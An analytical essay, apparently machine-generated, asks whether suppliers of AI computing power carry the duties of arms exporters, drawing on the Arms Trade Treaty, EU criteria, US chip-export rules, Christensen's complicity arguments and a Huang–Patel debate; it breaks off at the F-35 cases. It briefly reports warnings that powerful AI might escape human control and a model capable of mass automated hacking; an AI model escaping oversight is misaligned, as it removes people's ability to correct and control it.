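# Where the comparison between arms suppliers and suppliers of AI computing power fails

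## Compute suppliers, arms suppliers and the rules for selling arms

Developers train large AI models in data centres, running an enormous number of calculations on many thousands of specialised chips at once. *Compute* is the computing power used to train a model and later to run it. Few developers own all the compute they need, so they buy or rent it from compute suppliers, the firms that sell AI chips or rent out computing power that uses them. The most important customers here are the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

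Some people who think advanced AI is dangerous compare compute suppliers with arms dealers. Hardly anyone thinks an arms dealer may sell to whoever can pay, even though the dealer fires no shots. On this view, if a frontier lab is building something that could do harm on a huge scale, the firm that sells it computing power has the same duties as an arms dealer. In public, the comparison has come up mainly over chip sales to China. Applying it to labs in the supplier's own country is mostly an inference from general ideas about risk and complicity (responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong). Whether the inference works depends a good deal on what duties arms suppliers have, and these are more exact, and in places narrower, than the phrase "arms dealer" suggests.

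### From chip designer to frontier lab

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces who supplies whom in the AI industry, using more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. After filtering, its network has 4,520 organisations. The paper calls one organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work.

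In a typical order, the American firm Nvidia designs a chip and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make it. TSMC in turn depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Nvidia sells the chips, often through companies that build them into servers, to a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The cloud provider installs them in its data centres and rents out time on them. A frontier lab rents time to train its model, then rents more to run the model for its own customers. The cloud provider owns the chips throughout, and the lab may never physically handle them.

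Real supply chains are messier. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains frontier models, so it is both supplier and customer. Suppliers also invest in their customers, as when Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Access can also pass through intermediaries. Cen and colleagues list a case in which ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft Azure. They point out that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations jointly produce a system. Their map is incomplete because firms do not announce every deal.

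How much a seller can see of the buyer's work depends on what it supplies. TSMC sees a design and the size of an order. Nvidia knows which firms bought its chips and roughly how many, and its engineers may help a large customer get a system running, but it cannot routinely see what the chips are computing after the sale. The cloud provider sees the most because it still operates the machines. It knows who opened the account, how many chips the customer is using and for how long, and how much data moves between them. From this it can often guess that the customer is training a large model. It is much harder for the provider to tell what the model is learning or what the customer wants it for, because customers can encrypt their data and contracts commonly bar the provider's staff from customers' files. Even the lab does not fully know what a model will be able to do until it has trained and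 tested it.

### How an argument from analogy works

The comparison is an argument from analogy. Nearly everyone accepts that arms suppliers have a duty to refuse certain sales, but people disagree about whether compute suppliers do. Those who make the comparison argue that compute suppliers have the same duty because both kinds of supplier sell a powerful input to buyers whose later conduct could lead to deaths.

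Shared features alone prove little, because any two trades have many similarities and many differences. A difference defeats an analogy only when it removes the reason for the duty being extended. Suppose a city requires smoke alarms in hotels, and someone proposes the same rule for hostels. A hostel owner objects that hostels are cheaper than hotels. That is true but irrelevant, because hotels need alarms for the safety of people sleeping there, and people sleep in hostels too. A market trader would have a much better point in objecting that nobody sleeps in a market stall.

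A duty can have several reasons, and a difference between two cases may remove one reason but leave another. A failed analogy also does not show that there is no duty, since a stall may need a fire extinguisher for reasons that have nothing to do with hotels. The arms trade has many rules with different purposes, so the comparison with compute suppliers could hold for one rule and fail for another. The purpose of each rule therefore matters as much as its wording. If the drafters did not state a rule's purpose alongside it, readers have to infer it from the drafters' general aims.

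### The Arms Trade Treaty

*The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) is the main global agreement on selling conventional weapons, meaning those that are not nuclear, chemical or biological. Its stated aims are to set common standards for the international trade and end illicit dealing, in order to promote peace and security and reduce human suffering. It entered into force in December 2014. Beijer (2021), in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, counted 110 states parties, but eight large exporters had not joined, including Russia and the United States, where Nvidia and the biggest cloud providers are based. The treaty therefore shows what people expect of arms suppliers, but most compute suppliers are based in a country that has not accepted it as law.

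It also binds governments rather than firms. A government that joins must run a control system, under which companies need an export licence from the government to send controlled goods abroad. A company may also have responsibilities that a licence does not fulfil, but that is a separate question.

Article 2 of the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) covers eight categories of arms: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. It uses "transfer" to mean five activities of international trade: export, import, transit, trans-shipment (unloading and reloading goods) and brokering. A factory in Ohio that sells rifles to an Ohio police force makes no transfer. Neither does an army that ships its own tanks abroad for its own use, as long as its state keeps ownership. In the ATT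 Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024), which collects national practice, governments add that an export in their systems involves handing over title and control as well as moving the goods.

The treaty covers only arms that cross borders. Its preamble reaffirms each state's sovereign right to regulate arms that are exclusively within its own territory, so domestic sales are left to domestic law. Once weapons leave the country, they are beyond the reach of the seller's police and courts, and no single government can control them alone.

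Under Article 4, governments must also control parts and components, but only where the export is in a form that provides the capability to assemble one of the listed weapons. The rule is evidently meant to stop exporters from evading controls by, for example, shipping a fighter jet in pieces and declaring it as machinery. Practice falls well short of this requirement. Control Arms (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted only 53 states parties that regulate parts and components at all.

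**Prohibited transfers.** Article 6 contains the absolute bans, which apply to every kind of transfer, regardless of its benefits. A state may not authorise a transfer that would breach a binding measure of the UN Security Council, such as an arms embargo, or the state's obligations under other treaties. It also may not authorise a transfer if it knows, when it decides, that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks directed against civilians or other war crimes.

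Governments disagree about what counts as "knowledge". Most of those that answered the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation read it as sufficiently reliable information available to the state, and some include whatever the state should normally have been aware of, which obliges it to investigate. Others hold that the treaty requires actual knowledge. The wider reading also appears in Control Arms' *Arms Trade Treaty Articles 6 & 7 Flowchart and Indicator Checklist*, a tool for licensing officials, which ranks "would be used" above "could be used" and below "will be used". The checklist also notes that negotiators rejected a proposal to ban only those transfers made for the purpose of helping the crimes. The seller's motive is therefore irrelevant, but the buyer's state of mind matters for at least some of the listed crimes, such as genocide, which by definition requires an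 intent to destroy a group.

According to Control Arms, the purpose of the ban is prevention. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, which may take years to gather after the event. A government that waited for such proof before refusing a shipment would almost always refuse too late.

If Article 6 does not prohibit an export, the government must assess its risks under Article 7, which covers only exports. Officials assess whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. They also assess whether someone could use the arms to commit or facilitate a serious violation of international humanitarian law (the law of war) or human rights law, or an offence under the treaties on terrorism and organised crime that the exporting state has joined. They must also consider the risk of serious gender-based violence or serious violence against women and children.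 They then consider measures that might reduce these risks, such as a programme agreed with the importing state. If they still find an overriding risk of any of these harms, they must refuse the licence.

The treaty does not define "overriding". Governments told the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation that they take it to mean a substantial risk, a clear risk, a high potential, or harm that is more likely than not even after mitigation. Some read it as a risk that nobody can mitigate sufficiently. Beijer treats it as a balancing test in which a state may weigh the dangers against both the safeguards and the export's possible contribution to peace. Some governments have declared a narrower view, in which only safeguards may be weighed against the dangers. Control Arms also considers severity, so that a risk may be overriding either because the harm is likely or because it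 would be very grave, even though less likely.

In practice, the assessment looks at one recipient and one kind of weapon. Suppose a state's air force is fighting a war in which unlawful bombing has been reported, and its customs service, in a region far from the fighting, wants to buy pistols. Under Control Arms' approach, officials may not approve the sale just because customs officers do not carry out air strikes. They have to satisfy themselves that the pistols will not be diverted to the war. They should consider both intent and capability, since more weapons might not raise the risk if nobody in the receiving organization intends a violation.

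Article 7 has two conflicting purposes. The first is to keep an exporter from contributing to serious harm that it can foresee, while it can still refuse the sale. The second is to preserve access to weapons for self-defence, which the parties recognise as a right. A blanket refusal to sell would leave victims of aggression without weapons, so the rule has to allow some risky sales.

Under Article 7(7), a government that learns something new after granting a licence "is encouraged to reassess" it. Control Arms argues that a state's obligations continue after it grants a licence and that open-ended licences are inconsistent with this provision. But "encouraged" does not require a government to reassess, so the argument has to rely on the treaty's general aims.

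**Diversion** occurs when goods reach a user, or are put to a use, that the seller or its government did not approve. Article 11 requires every state involved in a transfer to take measures to prevent this. The exporting state must assess the risk beforehand and consider ways to reduce it. It may examine the parties to the deal, demand extra documents or assurances, or refuse the export. A state that detects a diversion must act on it, for instance by warning other states or opening an investigation. The article applies to the eight categories of finished arms and does not mention parts.

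The purpose here is to protect the decision to approve a sale. Officials make that decision for a particular buyer and use, and their judgement no longer applies if the goods end up with someone else.

### The EU's clear-risk and regional-stability tests

The European Union's own rules, set out in a document called the Common Position, are older than the treaty. In April 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) replaced the text of the eight criteria for judging a licence application with the wording now in force.

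Criterion Two is the clear-risk test. Member states must deny a licence if there is a clear risk that the recipient might use the goods to commit or facilitate internal repression, serious acts of gender-based violence, other serious violations of human rights, or serious violations of the law of war. The Council of the European Union's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025), the commentary for licensing officials, explains that combining "clear risk" with "might" requires less evidence than a clear risk that the goods *will* be used for repression. For example, it is enough that a police force buying armoured vehicles has a record of violence against protesters and that a tense election is coming. The official does not have to predict that those particular vehicles will be used against protesters. The criterion exists to protect people over whom the buyer has power,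 and it sets a low burden of evidence because abuses can seldom be proved in advance.

Criterion Four concerns regional peace, security and stability. Member states must refuse a sale, whatever the other criteria show, if there is a clear risk that the recipient would use the goods aggressively against another country or to press a territorial claim by force. "Would" is a more demanding test than "might", and the Council of the European Union tells officials to look into the recipient's intentions. It also tells them to consider effects that don't depend on aggressive intentions, such as whether the sale would upset a balance of power or make a neighbour feel threatened and import more arms. The purpose is to avoid starting, worsening or prolonging a conflict, and the Council adds in its guide that victims of aggression may still buy weapons.

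Some of the remaining provisions are more relevant to compute than the two famous tests. Under Criterion Five, governments consider whether the weapons could be used against their own forces or those of their allies, so European arms control already takes the seller's own safety into account. Article 6 of the Common Position extends the criteria to listed dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, when there are serious grounds for believing that the end-user will be armed forces, internal security forces or a similar body. Licences can also cover software and technology sent electronically. When a foreign manufacturer will build a component into a product for re-export, the Council of the European Union asks officials to consider how significant the component is to the finished product and how easily someone could remove it.

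### End-user certificates and checks after delivery

All these tests depend on knowing who will use the goods and what for, which the arms trade calls the *end use*. Under Article 5 of the Common Position, as amended by the Council of the European Union, member states may grant a licence only if they have reliable prior knowledge of the end use in the country of destination. That knowledge generally requires an end-user certificate or similar official document.

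An end-user certificate names the exporter, the end-user and the country of final destination, describes the goods and their quantity or value, and states what they are for. Where appropriate, the buyer also promises not to use them for anything else or re-export them. An exporting state may ask for more, such as proof that the buyer can store weapons safely, or consent to inspections. If the importer is a firm that resells on the local market, the Council of the European Union has officials treat that firm as the end-user, so the certificate does not cover the firm's customers. Cases are more complicated when the buyer is a private company or a research institute rather than an army. In these cases, officials should look hardest at the risk of diversion, which can mean that the goods pass to someone else or that the same buyer uses them for a different purpose.

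The certificate turns a buyer's stated plans into a signed commitment that an exporting government can later hold the buyer to. It is still a promise, and the Council warns officials that it cannot replace a full risk assessment, so there are also checks after delivery. The simplest is a delivery verification certificate, in which the importer confirms that the goods arrived. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, says the aim of this certificate is to ensure that they reached the intended destination. It shows where the weapons were on one day, but Beijer observes that it gives no long-term assurance against re-export.

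Some exporting states also carry out on-site inspections, which Bromley, Héau and Maletta (2022) define in *Post-shipment On-site Inspections* as physical checks by the exporting state, on the importing state's territory, of equipment it has already authorised and sent. The United States began them in 1990 with a programme called Blue Lantern, which in principle covers all its exports of military equipment. Several other states inspect only certain weapons, mainly small arms and complete systems, and only where diversion seems more likely. States inspect after shipment because most of the fully documented cases of diversion in an analysis the paper cites happened then, when the licensing office had finished its work. An inspection can reveal that a consignment is missing, deter further diversion, and give the two states a chance to discuss locks and record-keeping at the depot.

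Inspectors need the importing state's consent, though, and many exporters worry about the cost and about offending that state. Camello (2021), in *Post-export controls*, found that most European countries used end-user certificates but few checked whether buyers kept to them, and that Germany was then the only EU member systematically carrying out on-site checks. The arms side of the comparison is therefore uneven, since exporting governments have demanding formal duties before a sale but are much less strict in practice afterwards.

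### Where the two trades differ

Arms buyers acquire weapons to use or threaten force, while an AI developer intends no harm. Weapons mainly endanger people other than the seller, but the AI disasters that worry supporters of the comparison would endanger everyone, including the seller. Arms-trade rules cover goods that cross a border, often on their way to a foreign government, whereas most of the big buyers of compute are private firms in the seller's own country.

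## The case that compute suppliers have the duties of arms suppliers

### Amodei's remark and the H200 decision

On 20 January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the United States was making a big mistake by letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). This is the best-known public comparison of compute with arms. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, rejected it.

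The chip in question was the H200, which can train and run advanced models. President Trump had announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship it to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses such exports, formally changed its policy five days before Amodei spoke, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, the bureau had presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips. Under the new rule it considers each application on its merits, provided that the chip is no more powerful than the H200 and its equivalents and that the exporter meets a list of conditions.

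Some of the conditions resemble those in arms export licences. The Chinese buyer must verify who its own customers are (*know-your-customer checks*), so that barred organisations cannot rent the chips remotely. The exporter must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Other conditions have more to do with industrial policy. Sales to China may not delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before export, so the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to enter the United States on their way to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a 25 percent import duty that Trump proclaimed on certain advanced chips the day before the rule took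 effect.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology.

Amodei's remark was about selling chips to a foreign rival, not to labs in Nvidia's own country. Two months before Davos, Anthropic (2025) announced that it would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia would invest in Anthropic. heise's *Microsoft, Nvidia, and Anthropic* put that investment at up to $10 billion. Amodei could hardly have agreed to this if he thought the chips were like nuclear weapons no matter who held them. His comparison depends on the buyer being North Korea as much as on the product being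 a weapon. He also had a commercial interest in making it, since a shortage of chips in China would hold back Anthropic's competitors there, although he was criticising a supplier that had just agreed to invest in his company.

American export law draws a similar line. The January rule amends a section of the regulations headed "Regional stability" and keeps the presumption of refusal for most other sales of advanced chips to a group of countries under US arms embargoes, including China. A further rule in November 2026 extended controls to rented computing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as restricting chip sales to data centres in arms-embargoed nations. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) adds that overseas data centres serving companies from countries such as China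 and Russia must now identify their end users. So the US government already treats chips somewhat like arms when the customer comes from a country to which it would not sell arms. These rules do not apply when Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Virginia that rents them to an American lab.

### Why arming an oppressor makes the seller complicit

To extend the comparison from China to domestic labs, its supporters need an account of what an arms seller does wrong that doesn't depend on the buyer being a foreign enemy. The political philosopher James Christensen offers one in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*. He starts from the right to physical safety, which almost nobody denies. Governments have a duty to protect this right for their citizens, and in any realistic world they need weapons to do it. Some cannot make adequate weapons themselves, so they must be allowed to buy them, which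 means somebody must be allowed to sell. Christensen therefore rejects calls to abolish the arms trade.

The same right also limits the arms trade. It requires governments to protect their own citizens and not to deprive anyone else in the world of safety. A regime that tortures dissidents or attacks its neighbours violates the right. A government that arms such a regime facilitates its crimes and, Christensen argues, becomes complicit in them. The right also rules out selling some weapons that kill indiscriminately to any buyer. The argument is mostly about governments, but Christensen thinks the same reasons bind arms companies and that governments may force them to comply.

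Christensen lists four ways in which arms sales contribute to oppression. They give security forces the tools to coerce and kill, and they strengthen the regime against its opponents at home. They also strengthen it against foreign countries that might intervene to protect its victims. Finally, they show the regime that other governments will cooperate with it however it treats people. Only the first requires anyone to fire the weapons. A seller can therefore contribute to harm even if its weapons stay in a warehouse, because having them strengthens the regime.

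An exporting government might reply that it arms an oppressive regime to protect its own citizens, for instance because the regime helps to fight terrorists. Christensen demands evidence that the sale makes those citizens safer and that no acceptable alternative would do so. More importantly, a duty to protect someone is a duty to do so by permissible means. A person who is late for a friend's wedding may not drive through red lights to get there. A driver taking a dying passenger to hospital may take some risks that would otherwise be wrong, but must still take care not to hit anyone.

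Governments defend the supply of chips in similar terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the national security benefits of American leadership in AI to justify even its H200 rule, and the argument is easier to make for supplying American labs. On Christensen's reasoning, those benefits might well justify supplying labs in general, but not a lab whose work put other people in serious and unacceptable danger.

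Christensen's oppressors, however, have already done something wrong. One example is Uzbekistan, which received large quantities of American weapons after the attacks of September 2001. The US State Department itself described torture there as systematic in its report for 2006. The exporter had a record of past crimes from which it could predict more. Nobody has a comparable record for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, because it would be the first of its kind.

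### Products bought to affect other people

Christensen's later paper *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* draws a distinction that helps to classify compute. People buy a pizza or a novel mainly for its effect on themselves, so Christensen calls these products *self-affecting*. Weapons are *other-affecting*, since they enable the buyer to affect other people by injuring, killing or intimidating them. The buyer may ultimately want security or power, but gets it by using the weapons on others or threatening to.

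The distinction supports two presumptions about selling arms to oppressive and aggressive regimes. The seller should presume that the sale will make a difference, because buyers usually expect their weapons to affect someone and usually choose a supplier that offers some advantage over its competitors. The seller should also presume that the difference will be bad, because weapons do serious physical harm and such regimes often harm innocent people. Christensen imagines an official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence, which happens to show that the sale would change nothing. The official still seems to have acted wrongly, because anyone selling arms to such a regime should presume that the sale will do harm until the evidence shows otherwise.

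Compute does not fit neatly into either category. A games studio that rents chips to speed up its own animation is buying something close to a self-affecting product. A frontier lab rents them to build a model that millions of other people will use, and that may change the lives of many who never use it. Its purchase is other-affecting in that sense, but so is a bakery's purchase of flour. Whether an input is self-affecting or other-affecting depends largely on what the buyer makes with it, and most of a lab's customers pay for the effect its model has on them.

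The presumption that a sale makes a difference applies to compute fairly well. Labs spend billions of dollars on compute because they expect to build something with it, and they choose suppliers for price, speed or availability. The presumption that the difference will be harmful does not apply, because for arms it rests on the facts that the product injures people and that the buyer has a habit of injuring the innocent. Anyone who wants compute suppliers to presume that a sale to a frontier lab will do harm must replace both facts with evidence that what the lab is building is dangerous. If that evidence is good, the supplier is in much the same position as Christensen's official and should not approve the sale without examining it.

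### What a company owes when the sale is legal

Selling compute to a domestic lab is lawful and generally needs no export licence. But the UN bodies that have studied the arms trade do not accept the lawfulness of a sale as a sufficient defence when arms companies use it.

*Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* (2022), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, applies the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to arms companies. The principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, state what the UN expects of every business, but they are not law. Under them, a company should carry out *human rights due diligence*, which means finding out what harm its activities and business relationships might contribute to, acting on what it finds, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it. The Working Group holds that arms companies must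 carry out due diligence "regardless of export licence decisions", because their responsibility does not depend on whether governments meet their own obligations.

The Working Group had practical reasons for not trusting licences alone. Governments have motives to approve arms sales they should refuse, because they rely on arms companies for military equipment and jobs, and use arms sales to please allies. The Working Group's leading example was Yemen, where states in a military coalition received licensed weapons while UN experts were finding that some of the coalition's airstrikes may have been war crimes. The H200 decision involved a similar mixture of motives. AsiaOne reported that it followed months of lobbying by Huang, and it came with a duty that earns the government money on the sales. These motives don't show that the decision was wrong, but they do suggest that a company shouldn't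 treat a licence as proof that a sale is harmless.

In *Impact of arms transfers on human rights* (2025), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) reported that several large arms manufacturers rely on their governments' assessments instead of making their own. One review of the 15 largest makers of small arms found only one company with a policy that mentioned human rights, and that policy left the protection of people abroad mainly to their own governments. The office also described a Brazilian manufacturer whose firearms ended up with parties to the war in Yemen. UN investigators concluded that proper checks would have revealed suspicious features of the purchase and could have stopped the shipment. The office advises companies to treat the risk of complicity in gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance, because courts may hold firms or their directors liable.

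Supporters of the comparison can point out that the Working Group counts technology companies as part of the arms sector. Its definition covers the whole chain from research to repair and names dual-use products, including cloud services and operating systems, but only as things that may be used in or with arms. The definition clearly covers a cloud provider that runs targeting software for an air force, but not one that rents chips to a lab training a general-purpose model, unless the model later becomes part of a weapons system. Quoting "cloud services" without that condition would greatly overstate how far the note applies to compute.

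The Guiding Principles apply to companies in every sector, so a compute supplier has a responsibility to ask what harm its customers might do, whether or not it resembles an arms company. Arms companies are also expected to make more thorough checks where the risk is high, as in armed conflicts. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights says the effort should match the company's position in the supply chain and the risk that it will contribute to abuses. How thorough a compute supplier's checks should be therefore depends largely on whether frontier AI is a high-risk business in this sense, which the Working Group did not address.

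### Extending the argument to domestic labs

With these materials, someone could argue that the suppliers of American labs have an arms supplier's duties as follows:

1. A frontier lab cannot build its most capable models without enormous amounts of compute.
2. Only a few companies can supply compute on that scale.
3. Those companies know that the lab's work may lead to a catastrophe.
4. They profit from supplying the lab.
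5. A company that knowingly sells an essential means of putting other people's lives in serious danger shares responsibility for that danger, even if the buyer intends no harm.
6. Compute suppliers therefore have a duty to assess the risks of supplying each lab and to refuse if those risks are too great.

This is a reconstruction. Amodei, Christensen and the UN bodies provide support for parts of it, but none of them makes the whole argument.

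There is strong evidence for the premise that computing power is essential to AI labs. Anthropic committed $30 billion to one cloud provider, which it would not have done if it could manage without computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security also relies on this premise when it limits shipments, partly to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. But supplying something essential is not enough to give a company special duties, since labs also need electricity and hardly anyone compares power companies with arms dealers.

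Chips differ from electricity partly because they have few sellers. Cen and colleagues' map of the industry runs through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and a lab would struggle to replace any of them quickly. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reported Amodei's view that the United States is "many years ahead of China" in making chips, so American labs cannot simply turn to Chinese suppliers for equally good ones. The premise that there are few sellers is weaker for cloud providers, since a lab can choose among several, and some of them also design their own chips. The number of sellers matters because a supplier with many competitors can say that the lab would buy elsewhere. When arms exporters make this argument, Christensen replies that some of them, particularly the United States, have weapons of a quality that other suppliers lack. The same reply applies to Nvidia, but much less to a cloud provider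 with ordinary spare capacity.

Suppliers can hardly say that nobody warned them of AI's dangers. Fortune (2026), summarising an essay that Amodei published a few days after the Davos interview, noted that he had warned for years that AI could help people to develop biological or chemical weapons, and that powerful AI might escape human control. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote in the essay that he expected AI to be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if progress continued. His company's investors and suppliers have presumably noticed these public statements.

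But the suppliers know only that a well-informed customer thinks a catastrophe is possible. They do not know that one is likely, or that this customer would cause it. Amodei has continued to build the technology, and presumably thinks that Anthropic can do so responsibly. An arms exporter who reads a report of systematic torture has much better evidence about the buyer. So the sources support the claim that suppliers have been warned, but not the further claim that the danger is serious enough to create a duty. People who think the warnings are exaggerated will reject the argument at this point, whatever they think about arms dealers.

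The fact that compute suppliers profit is a weaker reason than it seems for holding them to the duties of arms suppliers. Christensen points out that locksmiths and insurers also profit from other people's wrongdoing, and nobody wants to close them down. A government that gave weapons to a torturer would be no less complicit than one that sold them. Profit mainly helps rebut the excuse that investigating customers costs too much, since a company that earns billions from a customer can afford to investigate it.

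Compute suppliers have one financial tie to their customers that an ordinary arms exporter lacks. Christensen observes that many arms exporters have what they wanted once the buyer has paid. If rebels destroyed the weapons the next day, the exporter's plan would not suffer. Nvidia's investment in Anthropic gives it an interest in what the lab later does with the compute. In September 2026 Nvidia was considering putting up to $10 billion into Anthropic's stock-market flotation, according to a source in CNA's *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO* (2026). Such an investor gains from the lab's success and would lose from a disaster, so it does not want the harm, but it cannot claim that the customer's plans do not concern it.

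**Shared responsibility for a danger.** The argument depends most on this premise, which is almost entirely an addition to Christensen's view. Christensen holds sellers complicit in crimes, and a lab that trains a risky model has not obviously committed one. A supporter would therefore have to show that exposing people to a large risk can itself violate their right to security. Christensen's example of a driver who runs red lights on the way to a wedding gives some support. The driver doesn't want to hurt anybody, but Christensen still condemns the driving because it recklessly endangers other people. However, the example shows only that the driver acts wrongly, not that whoever sold the driver petrol does too.

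Even if the argument succeeds, it will not forbid selling compute to frontier labs in general. Christensen accepts the arms trade because weapons have a legitimate use, and compute has many more. Suppliers would have a duty to distinguish between labs, and perhaps between projects within a lab.

These duties would also differ between suppliers. Christensen notes that a government lending air support to rebels can recall its jets if the rebels start killing civilians, but a government that has sent rifles cannot get them back. A company that sells chips outright is like the government that sent rifles, so it has to make its judgement before the sale. A cloud provider is more like the government with the jets, because it still controls the machines. It can reasonably take on a customer it has some doubts about, but it has less excuse for continuing to serve that customer once the doubts prove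 justified.

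## The case that compute is an ordinary input and the comparison fails outright

### Huang's defence of selling chips

Jensen Huang thinks it is "lunacy" to compare chips with nuclear weapons, as Amodei did. He said so in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Patel did not claim to know whether America should sell chips to China, but he argued against Huang's position to test his reasons.

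Patel began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced a few days earlier. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and held it back so that companies could fix the flaws first. Patel asked whether a Chinese lab with enough chips to train such a model and run millions of copies of it would threaten the United States.

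Huang's most general answer was that the comparison with arms would apply equally to ordinary processors, memory chips and electricity. AI needs all three, and hardly anyone regards electricity suppliers as arms suppliers. Patel replied that the United States does restrict exports of the technology for making the most advanced memory chips, so the conclusion Huang considered absurd is already partly government policy. Earlier in the interview, Huang had also pointed out that scientists use Nvidia's chips for drug discovery, fluid dynamics and particle physics. Patel observed that pharmaceuticals and quantum research did not account for the $60 billion Nvidia was earning each quarter, most of which came from AI.

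Huang also argued that China could manage without Nvidia. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of computing capacity, and China had plenty of that. Chinese factories make less advanced chips, but energy is abundant there, so labs can connect more chips together. China also has about half the world's AI researchers, and Huang believes better algorithms have improved AI more than better hardware has. Patel cited estimates that China had about a tenth of America's computing power, and said Huawei's 910C chip offered between a third and a half of what an H200 does. Huang replied that the Chinese use twice as many. Neither had production figures that would settle the matter.

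Huang argued that China already had more than enough compute to build a model like Mythos. Patel denied that there was a threshold. Any additional compute helps, because a lab can use it to train a better model or run more copies of an existing one, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Extra compute also affects which lab builds such a model first. Anthropic could give American companies time to make repairs only because no Chinese lab had already released a similar model. Huang responded that any additional sale is good for the American technology industry, which may be true but does not contradict Patel's argument.

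The benefits of selling to China are the most developed part of Huang's case. Chinese labs publish many models that anyone can download. If Chinese developers work on Nvidia's chips, those models will run best on American hardware wherever people use them. If the United States gives up the Chinese market, Huawei gains the customers and revenue it needs to build a rival system and sell it to the rest of the world. Patel doubted that sales create this kind of loyalty. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China, and Chinese competitors flourished anyway. Anthropic already runs its models on three different kinds of chip. Huang replied that switching car brands is far easier than leaving a computing platform on which years of software depend. He may well be right, but a benefit to American industry can justify accepting a risk without showing that the risk is absent. When Patel asked whether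 the risk existed, Huang described what would be lost by not selling.

Finally, to address misuse, Huang wants American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other and their countries to agree on what not to use AI for. Patel did not pursue this. The proposal is sensible, but under the Arms Trade Treaty, states must still refuse an export that remains too risky after confidence-building measures.

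Huang conflates two claims: that compute has too many uses to be like a weapon, and that a particular sale changes nothing because the buyer will have enough compute without it. They need separate answers because either could be true without the other. Tear gas has few uses, but a police force can buy it from many countries. A town with only one water company cannot easily replace its supplier, even though water has many uses.

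### Is compute too general to be like a weapon?

The claim about generality has support from people who don't sell chips. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power its developers used. It argues that American policy adopted compute as a measure of danger largely because officials can count chips and license shipments, whereas intentions and uses are much harder to observe.

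Gupta and Reddie's military examples involve very little compute. Ukraine's armed forces use models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, running on hardware about 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A rule based on computing power would miss systems like these and catch large systems that have nothing to do with weapons. Gupta and Reddie therefore propose testing what a system can do, taking account of its data and algorithms as well as its compute.

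This is a good argument against using compute as the only measure of danger, but it gives less support to the claim that compute suppliers have no special duties. Small models can guide drones, but it doesn't follow that large ones are safe. People who worry about frontier labs are worried about abilities that have so far appeared first in very large models. Under Gupta and Reddie's broad definition of weaponisation, a system that can produce working attacks on unknown software flaws also has a weaponised capability, whatever its developer intended. A model with the abilities Patel attributed to Mythos would probably qualify, and the chips that trained it would then be inputs to something weapon-like.

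Whether that matters depends on how arms law treats inputs. Exporting governments do not accept, as a general excuse, a supplier's claim that it sells only an ingredient and that whoever turns it into a weapon is responsible for the result. The Arms Trade Treaty's bans and risk assessment apply to parts as well as finished weapons, within the limits of Article 4, and courts in Britain and the Netherlands have recently heard cases about exports of parts for the same model of aircraft.

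### The F-35 cases

Eight partner countries jointly produce the F-35 combat aircraft. British firms are the only source of many of its components and also make its ejection seats and the tail sections of its fuselage. Israel is a customer rather than a partner. It buys finished aircraft and can draw spare parts from a stock that all F-35 operators share.

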